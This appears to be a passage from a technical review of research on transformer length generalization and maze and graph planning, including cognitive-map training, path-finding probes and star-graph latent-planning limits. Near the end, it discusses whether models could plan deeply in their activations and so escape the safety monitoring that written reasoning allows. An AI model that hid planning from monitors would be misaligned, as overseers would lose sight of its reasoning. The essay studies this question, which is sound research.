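Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute, from the size of C-RASP programs, how long texts must be to identify the right program, even for programs with only two layers of counting. Texts of up to $N$ tokens are enough only if any two different programs of the allowed size disagree on at least one of them. If we could compute $N$ from the program size, we could find out whether a program accepts any text at all by trying every text up to that length. But a C-RASP program can encode equations between whole numbers, so that it accepts a text only if the counts of its letters solve them, and no algorithm can decide, for every such system of equations, whether it has a solution. The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size.

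This applies to the worst case, and to transformers whose attention calculations become more precise as the text gets longer. For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues found a computable bound that is exponential in the size of the program, and proved that some programs need a bound that large. For example, the rules "at least 1,000,000 a's" and "at least 1,000,001 a's" each take only about 20 binary digits to write, but they agree on every text with fewer than a million tokens.

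The number of examples matters as well as their length. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound on how many examples suffice from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. They used this bound to explain why transformers fail to extrapolate on PARITY restricted to texts with at most 50 a's, even though a C-RASP program exists for every limit $k$ on the number of a's. The known program for restricted PARITY grows with $k$, so the bound grows exponentially with $k$. A program that only checks whether a text has more than $k$ a's grows with the number of digits in $k$, so its bound is polynomial in $k$. In their experiments, transformers did much better on this counting task than on restricted PARITY. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper bound doesn't show that restricted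 PARITY needs so many examples.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) bounds the number and length of examples together. One of its tasks is to detect whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. If the alphabet has 15 letters, a string of 14 can't contain them all. A random string of 15 contains them all about three times in a million, and a random string of 60 does 78% of the time. Short strings therefore give the model few examples of what happens once every letter has appeared.

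In general, Henry and colleagues describe the difference between the trained transformer and the correct one as a machine that steps through a chain of states and never returns to one it has left. If the chain has at most $C$ steps and the alphabet has $s$ letters, then with $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ letters, the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a(K)},\qquad a(K)=P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C\big)$$

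Here $B$ grows with the size of the networks, and $a(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. The table shows the case of two letters and a chain of 20 steps.

| Maximum length of training strings | Examples needed, relative to very long strings |
|---|---|
| 19 | No guarantee with any number |
| 20 | 1,048,576 times as many |
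| 30 | 20 times as many |
| 40 | 1.8 times as many |
| 60 | About the same |

Increasing the length from 20 to 40 helps as much as multiplying the number of examples by about 590,000. Henry and colleagues found the same general pattern in experiments on three kinds of task, where the test strings were five times longer than those in training. More complex tasks needed more and longer examples, but the size of the trained model mattered little.

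The theorem's constants are enormous at the precision of real networks, so it gives rates but no usable numbers. It also leaves out position information, which most language models receive. Still, if the theory covers mazes, it suggests that a maze model would gain more from somewhat longer training routes than from many more short ones.

### Can a fixed-depth network solve a maze?

Theoretical results about checking a given route through one fixed maze may not extend to finding a route through a maze described in the prompt, which is harder. Kim and colleagues chose their task partly because they believe it lies outside a class of problems called TC⁰, which would make it impossible to solve "through mere next-token prediction".

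A circuit passes bits through layers of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) defines TC⁰ as the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. The circuits may get wider for larger inputs, but not deeper. Similarly, a transformer has the same number of layers however long the prompt is. Zetzsche and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can solve only TC⁰ problems in one pass, even if its numerical precision grows polynomially with the length of the text.

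Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers for their claim, but they don't prove that grid mazes lie outside TC⁰. In a maze without loops, an agent can reach the goal by keeping one hand on the wall. It only has to remember its position and direction, which takes memory proportional to the logarithm of the maze's size. The problem is therefore in L, the class of problems solvable with that little memory. L contains all of TC⁰, but nobody has proved that it contains anything more. Proving that these mazes lie outside TC⁰ would show that it does, which would be a major result.

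Eric Allender and colleagues showed in *Planar and Grid Graph Reachability Problems* (2009) that deciding whether two squares of a maze are connected is at least as hard as every problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no fixed-depth transformer can decide in one pass whether two squares are connected for mazes of every size. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), which relies on this assumption for a different task, describes it as widely believed but unproven. The mazes of Kim and colleagues always have exactly one route, so the result applies to them only if finding that route is about as hard as deciding whether one exists.

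In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still listed superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. That November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about which polynomials are hard to compute. The result concerns circuits that add and multiply, so it doesn't settle what threshold circuits can do (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Theorists had based many conditional results on that hypothesis, so its refutation is a reason to be careful with widely believed assumptions.

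Kim and colleagues refer specifically to fixed-precision transformers, for which the claim may not depend on the unproved separation. The version that Henry and colleagues study behaves like a machine with a fixed number of states, so it can't store the walls of an arbitrarily large maze. It also can't decide whether a text of arbitrary length has more a's than b's, so this kind of limitation is not specific to planning.

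Even if the separation holds, it only rules out a network that works for every size of maze, so one could still solve all mazes up to 20×20. A network could first find which squares are one move apart, then join these links to find squares up to two moves apart, then four, and so on. Nine doublings cover 512 moves, which is longer than any route in a 20×20 grid without repeated squares. Kim and colleagues' model, Llama-3-8B, has 32 layers. Each doubling might take several layers, and training might never find this method, but the TC⁰ argument doesn't exclude it. As mazes grow, a model that answers in one pass would eventually fail even if it had learned the rules for moving, so failure on much larger mazes would be poor evidence against internal structure.

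Intermediate text removes the limit on depth, because the model can read and build on what it has written. It could write out the wall-following walk square by square, with each step depending only on nearby squares. But the text has to be long enough. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that chains of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length stay within TC⁰. With two symbols and $\log_2 n$ steps, there are only $n$ possible chains, and a constant-depth circuit can check them all at once. Longer chains can in principle solve problems outside TC⁰. Kim and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify what form the text should take, and they compared several forms in their experiment.

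## The Gridworld experiment: training on small grids, testing on larger ones

In a 2024 study, Kim and colleagues trained copies of a single 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-8B, on the same small mazes and varied the text that each copy wrote before its answer. Copies that wrote nothing, or only the squares along the route, mostly failed on larger mazes. Copies that first wrote out a search of the maze did much better.

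The length of each side of a grid was chosen at random, from 2 to 10 for training and from 2 to 20 for testing. The model trained on 50,000 mazes, seeing each once, and was then tested on 3,000. Every maze had exactly one valid route. The coordinates were shifted at random, so the model had already seen large numbers during training.

Larger mazes also take more text to describe. The descriptions averaged 332 tokens in training and 531 in the test, and the longest were 631 and 1,323 tokens, respectively.

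### What each copy writes

In this drawing of the running example, S is the start, G the goal, W a wall and P the pit.

```
y=2    .   .   W   G
y=1    .   W   .   .
y=0    S   .   .   P
      x=0  1   2   3
```

The direct-answer copy writes only the route: right, right, up, right, up.

The chain-of-thought baseline first lists the squares along the route with the move made from each, and then gives the route. The printed sample also opens with a row of empty step headings, one per move. If all the training examples looked like this, the model had to set the length of the route before writing any squares, which may have hurt its performance.

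The third kind of copy writes what Kim and colleagues call a cognitive map, in three stages. In the sampling stage, it lists the possible moves at a square. In the propagation stage, it works out which squares those moves connect. It repeats these two stages until the search joins the start and the goal. In the backtracking stage, it goes back along the squares that connect them.

The map can run in either direction. A forward map searches from the start and backtracks from the goal. A backward map searches from the goal, asking at each square which neighbours lead into it, and then retraces the route from the start. This is the backward map for the small maze, with the one useful entry at each step in bold:

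| Step | Square under examination | Moves that lead into it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,2), the goal | down from (3,3), **up from (3,1)**, right from (2,2), left from (4,2) |
| 2 | (3,1) | down from (3,2), up from (3,0), **right from (2,1)**, left from (4,1) |
| 3 | (2,1) | down from (2,2), **up from (2,0)**, right from (1,1), left from (3,1) |
| 4 | (2,0) | down from (2,1), up from (2,−1), **right from (1,0)**, left from (3,0) |
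| 5 | (1,0) | down from (1,1), up from (1,−1), **right from (0,0)**, left from (2,0) |
| Backtrack | | right from (0,0), right from (1,0), up from (2,0), right from (2,1), up from (3,1) |

The copy writes only the contents of the last column, under numbered headings. Most of the entries are useless because they are walls, pits, squares off the grid or squares the search has already covered. In the "marked" version of the map, the copy writes "cut" beside these entries. In the "unmarked" version, it writes all four entries without comment, so it has to work out which one to follow without writing down the reason.

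Both directions are breadth-first searches, which cover all the squares one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on. The forward map of this maze has 32 entries, while the backward map has only 20. Going up at the start leads into a dead end three squares long. The forward search follows it to its end, but the backward search never reaches it.

The chain-of-thought baseline is the same text without the search, which makes its labels confusing. The backward map backtracks from the start, so the "backward" chain of thought lists the route from start to goal, and the "forward" one lists it from goal to start.

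Including a map makes the output much longer. The correct direct answers to the test mazes average 47 tokens, while outputs with an unmarked backward map average 1,146. The longest output with such a map is 2,130 tokens in training and 6,134 in the test.

### Planning in one go or move by move

In what Kim and colleagues call optimal planning, the model writes the whole route at once, and only the one correct route counts as a success. In reachable planning, the model makes one move at a time, and the environment returns the model's new position and the moves that are safe from there. The model succeeds if it reaches the goal within 200 moves, including any detours.

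Reachable planning is a much weaker test of planning. In the small maze, the open squares form a single corridor nine squares long, with the goal at one end and the start three squares from the other. Choosing at random among the safe moves would take $8^2-3^2=55$ moves on average to reach the goal, and would reach it within 200 moves about 98% of the time. Success on the smaller mazes needs no lookahead, though random moves would do far worse in a large maze with many branches.

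| Text before the answer | Optimal, backward | Optimal, forward | Reachable, backward | Reachable, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Chain of thought | 0.265 | 0.252 | 0.287 | 0.339 |
| Marked map | 0.705 | 0.585 | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| Unmarked map | 0.765 | 0.618 | 0.724 | 0.816 |

Every map beats every baseline by a wide margin. The smaller differences are harder to interpret because the table has only one figure per method, and the order of the methods might have changed with a second training run. For instance, marking the useless squares helped in reachable planning but hurt slightly in optimal planning.

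For each kind of map, the backward version did better at optimal planning. Kim and colleagues connect this with LAMBADA, an earlier system that improved language models' reasoning by working backwards from the conclusion. In the sample maze, the backward map is also shorter, which gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. If most of their mazes resemble the sample, this may be a simpler explanation.

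Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the map to see which ones mattered. When the search listed only squares on the correct route, optimal success fell to between 28% and 30%, hardly better than the chain of thought. A model that writes only the correct square at a junction has to pick the branch that reaches the goal before it has written anything about either branch. With the full map, it can pick after the search has finished. Removing the backtracking stage reduced optimal success less, to between 41% and 53%.

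An earlier workshop version, *Can language model plan in extrapolated environments?*, states that mere next-token prediction "inherently fails to extrapolate" on this task. That is too strong, since the copies that write maps also produce them by next-token prediction, but learned to predict different text.

### What the averages hide

The scores in the table mix interpolation and extrapolation, because the test grids include small ones. Each side has 19 possible lengths, which gives $19^2=361$ pairs of lengths. In 81 of these pairs (22%), neither side exceeds 10. The direct-answer copy scored 0.190, which is below this share, so it could have solved 85% of the small grids and none of the larger ones.

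The best map's score can't come from small grids alone. Even if that copy solved every one of them, its success rate $r$ on the larger grids would have to satisfy

$$\frac{81}{361}+\frac{280}{361}\,r\ \ge\ 0.765,$$

which gives $r\ge0.70$.

Some of the larger grids have fewer squares than a 10×10 grid, which has 100. A 2×20 grid has only 40, but it counts as extrapolation because one of its sides exceeds 10. Of the 280 larger sizes, 106 have no more than 100 squares. The last column of the next table gives the lowest success rate on the other 174 sizes that would still produce each copy's score, assuming the copy solved all the small grids and all of those 106 sizes.

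| Optimal planning | Score | Minimum where a side exceeds 10 | Minimum with more than 100 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.190 | 0% | 0% |
| Backward chain of thought | 0.265 | 5% | 0% |
| Best forward map | 0.618 | 51% | 21% |
| Best backward map | 0.765 | 70% | 51% |

These figures assume that the 3,000 mazes were spread evenly over the sizes. They are lower limits, and the true rates are probably higher, because it is unlikely that any copy solved every small grid. So the best map extrapolated, by a demanding standard. The chain of thought must have solved a few mazes beyond the training sizes, but those could all have been long and thin.

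### Size or complexity?

Kim and colleagues also measured how hard each maze was. If the route has $L$ moves, and $A_s$ is the number of safe moves at the $s$-th square along it, the complexity is

$$C=\sum_{s=1}^{L}\log A_s$$

$C$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that someone choosing at random among the safe moves would follow the entire correct route. In the small maze, each of the five squares has two safe moves, counting the move back, so the probability is 1 in 32 and $C=5\log 2=3.47$.

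| Complexity | Training mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.90 | 17.28 |
| Maximum | 15.10 | 33.84 |

The average test maze is therefore more complex than the hardest training maze, for which the random chance is about 1 in 3.6 million.

On the larger grids, the baselines succeeded mostly in reachable planning and where one side stayed short. Kim and colleagues found that the successful cases typically had a complexity within the training range, and suggest that complexity may matter more than size. By that standard, many of the baselines' apparent extrapolations were interpolation. But with the maps, models still succeeded more than 40% of the time at a complexity of 25, and more than 20% of the time on descriptions of 1,200 tokens, about twice the longest in training.

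The measure is flawed because it counts turning back as a choice. A corridor of 22 moves with no side branches has a complexity of 14.6, almost as high as the hardest training maze, although the solver has nothing to decide. The measure also counts a dead end of one square the same as one of twenty. Complexity here therefore largely measures the length of the route.

A later experiment held the grid size constant. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. In one version, they placed every training map, originally 3×3 to 6×6, inside a 10×10 map, so the start and goal were never more than five squares apart along either axis. The copy that answered directly from a list of coordinates got 71% right at the training distances. With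 the map size unchanged, its accuracy fell to 1% at a distance of six and to zero at seven or more.

### Searching by moving

Kim and colleagues also trained a copy to explore by depth-first search. This search follows a passage until it has nowhere new to go, then returns to the last junction and tries another passage. In the small maze, their sample search goes up into the dead end, comes back and reaches the goal after 11 moves instead of five.

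This copy reached the goal in 94.5% of the test mazes, against 88.5% for the best map copy. However, its number of moves grew roughly with the square of the shortest route's length, while the map copy's routes were close to the shortest. Kim and colleagues see a trade-off between planning offline, before the first move, and exploring online. On their project page, they compare offline planning to studying a map before a journey and online exploration to a GPS that recalculates after a wrong turn.

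The comparison also shows a problem with using extrapolation as a proxy for a cognitive map. In the reachable task, the copy of the model that scores highest on larger grids writes no map and doesn't choose its route in advance. It only has to remember where it has been, which is already in the record of its moves. Success on larger grids is better evidence of planning when the model has to choose the whole route before moving, as in the optimal task.

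### Trying to prompt for a map

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model could write such a map without training, from a few worked examples in the prompt. They used two sizes of Llama-3, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The test had 100 mazes, and the prompts included zero, one, two or four examples.

| o1's success rate | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples |
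|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0% | 18% | 34% | 38% |
| Chain of thought | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cognitive map | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

None of the other models exceeded 1% in any condition. Kim and colleagues conclude that cognitive maps are "unpromptable" and need special training.

The evidence for this is weak. The shared prompt specifies one move per turn, so a model given no examples had no indication that it should write a whole route. This could explain the zeros in the first column without any failure of planning. A model given examples had to copy an unfamiliar, very long format from at most four of them. The trials show only that these models couldn't do that reliably.

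The 38% scored by o1 is twice the score of the fine-tuned direct-answer copy, but o1 wrote hidden reasoning before its "direct" answer, so it doesn't belong in the same category. Kim and colleagues suggest that o1 may form something like spatial representations, though they say they can only speculate. No one outside OpenAI can say whether a 20×20 maze was extrapolation for o1.

Newer models do much better on similar tasks. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, without fine-tuning, solved 89% of random lake maps from 7×7 to 10×10. Those maps are smaller than Kim and colleagues' largest mazes, though, and often have several valid routes.

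### A taught search or an internal map?

The map in this experiment is text, and every training example for the map copies included a complete, correct map. The copies learned to list a square's neighbours, discard the blocked ones, continue from the rest and stop when they reached the other end. They then applied these steps more times than any training maze required. This is compositional extrapolation, and it requires the network to have some internal structure that functions as the transition rule. It doesn't require an internal map, because the text records where the search has been and the network only has to take the next step.

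Extrapolation to larger grids is also weaker evidence of an internal map when the model has been taught to search, because a model that writes out its search steps can solve those grids without such a map.

The direct-answer copy is more informative on this point because it cannot write out steps before answering, so any planning has to happen in its activations. Its failure suggests that training on 50,000 routes did not produce latent planning that works on larger grids. This is only moderate evidence, because one wrong move in a long route counts as a complete failure.

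Kim and colleagues also see the speed at which the map copies learned as human-like. With the marked backward map, reachable success was 79% after 8,000 mazes, or 500 of the 3,125 training steps, and the training error fell faster than for the baselines. But a map is easy to predict because most entries differ by one from a square a few lines above, whereas the first word of a direct answer depends on the whole maze. The error should therefore fall quickly whether or not the model learns as people do.

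A model that writes out a search may not be solving the problem by following the steps it writes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 30×30 mazes. Some models were trained only on mazes and their solutions, while others also saw written records of A*, a standard search algorithm that examines the most promising squares first. For some of the models given records, the researchers swapped the records so that each maze came with a search of a different maze. On new mazes of the same kind as those in training, models trained without records solved 10.0%, those with correct records 79.9%, and those with swapped records 83.3%. Most of the benefit evidently didn't depend on the record matching the maze.

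They also trained on records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested on mazes that needed longer records. Accuracy fell from 67.8% within the training range to 16.2% at 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Among the correct answers at that length, only 52% followed a valid search. Kim and colleagues scored the final route, so their success rates don't measure how often the map before it was correct.

The results for a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, seem to differ from those for the small models, although Valmeekam and colleagues consider them largely consistent. On mazes with long corridors, a type absent from training, Qwen3-8B solved 78% after training on routes alone, 99% with correct records and 77% with swapped ones. Swapped records also gave no improvement over routes alone on three of the other four types. Qwen3-8B is much closer to Llama-3-8B than the small models are, so the content of the maps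 probably did matter for Kim and colleagues. The collapse when they removed the alternatives also supports this, although removing them made the text shorter too. Training on swapped maps would separate the two explanations.

Whether a model needs to write out a search depends on the maze. In their main experiment, Neuhaus and colleagues trained one copy of a model to restate the positions of the player, the goal and the holes after each move of a correct route, without exploring alternatives. Trained on maps up to 6×6, it solved 75% of larger maps whose start and goal were further apart than in training. A copy trained on A* records solved 74%, and a copy trained to answer directly solved 7%. These results seem to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that chain of thought hardly extrapolated.

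On the lake maps, however, any safe route counts, and heading roughly towards the goal often works. On larger maps where every shortest route used at least three of the four directions, and so moved away from the goal at some point, the A* copy solved 48%. A copy trained without search records, which restated the positions and described in words how it chose each move, solved 22%. Training it on several correct routes per map raised this to as much as 43%. Where every shortest route used all four directions, the A* copy solved 17% and the best copy without search records solved 13%. Writing out the search seems to help most where simply heading towards the goal fails, and the single-route mazes of Kim and colleagues may include many such cases.

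These scores can't show whether a network holds a map of the maze in its activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for one directly in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It trains a classifier to predict, from the network's activations and a square's coordinates, whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Kim and colleagues didn't run this kind of test. On their direct-answer copy, it could have helped distinguish a network that never represented the walls of a larger maze from one that did but still couldn't find a path.

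## Other path-finding experiments: new maps, longer routes and hidden steps

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the larger grids had both new layouts and longer routes. Tong and colleagues tested the two changes separately, and their small transformers handled new maps but not longer routes.

### New maps

Kim and colleagues described each maze in the prompt, whereas Tong and colleagues gave the network only the names of two squares, so it had to have learned the map beforehand. Tong and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer network on 10 million random walks across all the maps. By the end of pretraining, it produced only moves that the map allowed, but never a shortest route. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes in a single map of 2,000 squares, where some neighbouring squares were not linked. The network answered with a string of compass directions, without a chain of thought, and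 any shortest route counted as correct.

The three test maps shared no squares with the training map and ranged from 30×30 to 50×50. Even when the fine-tuning data covered only about a sixth of the training map, the network averaged 94% on the test maps for routes no longer than those in training.

The prompt gives no coordinates, so even a network that simply moved toward the goal would have had to learn each square's position from the random walks, and that knowledge is a modest kind of internal structure.

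Tong and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's activations, to estimate how many moves remained to the goal, in ten classes of two moves each. On a map that the probe had not trained on, its accuracy rose from 36% in the first layer to 86% in the sixth. A network with this information could pick whichever neighbouring square is closer to the goal. However, the probe had two layers, and they found no linear probe that worked well, so the probe may have done part of the calculation itself.

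### Longer routes

The fine-tuning routes had at most 20 moves. To find out why the network failed on longer ones, Tong and colleagues cut each long test route into two parts that were both within the training length, and asked the network for each part separately. A 30-move route might become two 15-move routes, for example. The success rate on whole routes then splits into two terms:

$$P(\text{whole})=P(\text{whole}\mid\text{both parts})\,P(\text{both parts})+P(\text{whole, but not both parts})$$

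| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| A single part correct | 0.920 | 0.893 |
| Both parts correct | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Whole route correct, given both parts correct | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| Whole route correct, but not both parts | 0.082 | 0.061 |

For the longer group, the formula gives $0.589\times0.796+0.061=0.530$, as in the first row.

Long routes don't fail only because they contain more difficult stretches. Even when the network can solve both parts of a route, it solves the whole route in only 81% of cases for the shorter group and 59% for the longer one. That drop accounts for about three quarters of the fall in whole-route success. The parts themselves get only slightly harder, which accounts for about a sixth.

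The network can solve the pieces, but it becomes unreliable when it has to keep applying the same rule throughout one long answer. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, a term that describes the failure but doesn't explain why it happens.

A constant error rate per move is not enough to explain it. If the routes in the two groups average 25 and 35 moves and the parts are equal halves, the success rates on the parts correspond to an error on about 0.65% of moves in both groups. The success rates on whole routes correspond to about 1.0% of moves in the shorter group and 1.8% in the longer one. Unfamiliar positions in the text are also an unlikely cause, because the random walks in pretraining were much longer than any route in fine-tuning.

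Another explanation fits the table. When the network fails on at least one part, it still finds the whole route 53% of the time in the shorter group and 30% in the longer one, so it probably doesn't solve two parts and join them. It may instead choose each move according to how far away the goal is. The early moves of a 35-move route would then be the difficult ones, because the goal is further away than any goal in fine-tuning. The number of times the network has applied its rule wouldn't matter. The decomposition can't distinguish this explanation from recursive instability, but the position of the first mistake could. It should come early in the route if unfamiliar distance is the problem, and late if recursive instability is.

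### More data, rewards and extra attempts

Of the fine-tuning data's properties, coverage mattered most for success on new maps. Coverage is the share of the map's squares that appear in the data as a start or a goal. Tong and colleagues kept the number of examples roughly constant and varied both coverage and the number of different goals paired with each start. At 4% coverage, more goals per start raised success only from 8% to 29%. At 32% coverage, they raised it from 47% to 91%. When the number of examples was small, using more questions with fewer answers each also helped. Success was 94% with one answer per question and 82% with 32.

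Adding a few longer examples fixed the failure on longer routes, which good coverage had not done. When the researchers added routes of 32 and 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, success on 30-move routes rose to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 and 24 moves helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and routes of 80 moves made the network worse. This fits the theoretical result that somewhat longer examples can help more than many short ones. But a 30-move route is no longer an extrapolation in length once training includes 34-move routes, so the network had not become better at extrapolating.

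Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a shortest route and 0 for anything else, never exceeded the best supervised result either. Supervised fine-tuning improved at first and then overfitted, while reinforcement learning remained stable for many passes through the data. Tong and colleagues suggest that rewards help most when a good answer is hard to produce and easy to check. In their task a program can compute the correct route, so supervised examples are easy to produce and already as good as possible.

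They also let the network try ten times and kept the shortest route. This improved success at every route length, but success still fell with length in much the same way. With ten attempts, the network trained by reinforcement learning only matched the supervised network's success with one attempt, possibly because the rewards had made its routes less varied.

These experiments used small networks on artificial maps. As a partial check, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, choosing the data in the same way. Broad coverage of the types of operation worked best in two of the three categories and tied for best in the third. They did not repeat the length experiment on a larger model.

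### A graph without local cues

On a grid, a network can often do well by heading towards the goal. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a task where nothing like that works. A star graph has a source in the middle and several branches of equal length. The target is at the end of one branch, and the network has to name the first node on the way there. This one has three branches of three nodes:

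```
           7 --- 4 --- 9
         /
source 2 - 5 --- 1 --- 8 target
         \
           3 --- 6 --- 0
```

The network gets a list of the connections in random order instead of the drawing, such as "4 9, 2 5, 6 0, 1 8, 2 7, 3 6, 5 1, 2 3, 7 4", followed by the source, 2, and the target, 8. The answer is 5, the first step on the path from 2 to 8.

Nothing near the source distinguishes 5 from 7 and 3, because each connects to the source and to one node further out, and the numbers are random labels. The network can find the answer by working back from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5, or by following the branches outwards until one reaches 8. Otherwise it has to guess, and is right one time in three.

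A star graph also makes it easy to estimate how often a model without internal structure would pass, which was the main difficulty in the Bayesian calculation. With $k$ branches, the rate should be close to $1/k$. Xu and colleagues therefore report skill, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Xu and colleagues measure the number of planning steps by a graph's depth, which is the number of nodes on each branch. They excluded depth two, where the answer is directly connected to the target and a network could find it by simple matching. They trained each model on a single depth and number of branches, and required it to answer immediately so that any planning was latent. They count a depth as learned if a model does clearly better than chance with at least one of five branch counts between 2 and 10.

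| Model | Training graphs | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in the prompt | None | 7 |

Fine-tuned models thousands of times larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million parameters, learned only one or two more steps than it did. Making the small transformer deeper or wider did not help. But the larger models were much better with many branches. With ten branches, the small transformer failed even at depth three, where every fine-tuned model did almost perfectly.

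The table is weaker evidence about scale than it looks, because the larger models also had far fewer training graphs. Some of the results are also erratic. At depth five, GPT-4o learned graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but not four, while Qwen3-32B learned only those with four and five. Four branches should be no harder than ten, so whether a model learns the method in a given training run seems to depend partly on luck. More runs might raise the limit a little.

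OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested the March 2026 version with its hidden reasoning switched off. With three solved examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.63 at depth six. The model still did better than chance at depth seven, but not at depth eight. Newer models may do better.

### Finding a method and using it

Models trained only at depth five also worked at greater depths. Xu and colleagues give eight as the greatest depth at which a fine-tuned model still beat chance, although they also describe GPT-4o as succeeding four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine. Yet no model learned anything when they trained it directly at depth six. They report the same failure at depths seven and eight, but their detailed results stop at six.

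This is length scaling, and here extrapolation succeeded where direct training failed. A model can evidently carry out more steps than it can discover from final answers alone, probably because learning only part of the method doesn't improve its answers. A network that has learned to step back from 8 to 1, but not from 1 to 5, still has to guess.

The course of training fits this explanation. The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gave it chance accuracy. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs without improving on new ones. The larger models went through the same two stages.

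Xu and colleagues also studied the small transformer's attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the text contributes to the next calculation. They measured how much of the model's attention to the connections went to those between the source and the target. If it attended equally to all the connections, this share would be $1/k$. At depth four, where the model failed, the shares ranged from 0.10 to 0.49 and were always close to $1/k$. At depth three, with three to five branches, they were well above $1/k$. In the clearest cases, early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes progressively closer to the source, as we would expect if the model were working backwards.

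With two branches, the share stayed near one half even when the network succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network followed one branch outwards and chose the other if the first did not reach the target. Attention shows which information was available to the later calculation but does not prove that the network used it. Xu and colleagues also made these measurements only on the small transformer.

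The larger models' mistakes support the same account. On graphs deeper than those in training, many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. This was true of 95% of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned only depth three and did not extrapolate at all. A model would make this mistake if it had learned to step back exactly two connections from the target, which gives the right answer at depth three but the third node on the branch at depth five. Such a rule is a shortcut, even though it involves following the graph. The models that trained at depth five must have learned something more general than stepping back a fixed number of times, because they also solved depths three and four almost perfectly.

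### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier studies of latent planning on graphs had reached opposite conclusions. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan found that transformers trained to predict the next token failed completely on star graphs. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers that could look ahead at least 15 steps almost perfectly.

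Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their networks to write the whole route. During training, a network is given the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each node. Once it is given 5 in the graph above, it can find 1 without planning, because 1 is the only other node connected to 5. It can therefore learn to predict most of the route without learning how to choose the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

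Xu and colleagues removed this cheat by asking only for the first node. Their small transformer succeeded at depth three but still failed at depth four, so the cheat can't be the only obstacle. They also note that Bachmann and Nagarajan had not examined shallow graphs, where a network might have succeeded.

Saparov and colleagues mixed shallow and deep problems in training, so a network received some reward for a partial method and could learn a short search first, then extend it. They showed that transformers can plan many steps ahead in their activations. This is compatible with the result of Xu and colleagues, who showed how hard it is to find such a method when every training problem has the same depth.

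A control experiment supports the distinction. When Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the nodes from the target back to the answer, the larger models learned depth 20 within about 20 training updates. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training. With two branches, it could still solve depth six without writing anything, twice the depth it had discovered on its own. With more branches, it never got past depth three.

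Xu and colleagues conclude that if language models can't plan far ahead in their activations, they have to write down complex plans, which people can monitor for safety. But ordinary training text, like the data of Saparov and colleagues, contains problems of many depths, so models may learn to plan further ahead in pretraining than they do when trained on a single depth. The result for GPT-5.4, which had no special training on these graphs, is more relevant, but it applies to one model and one kind of graph.

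### Map size, distance and route length

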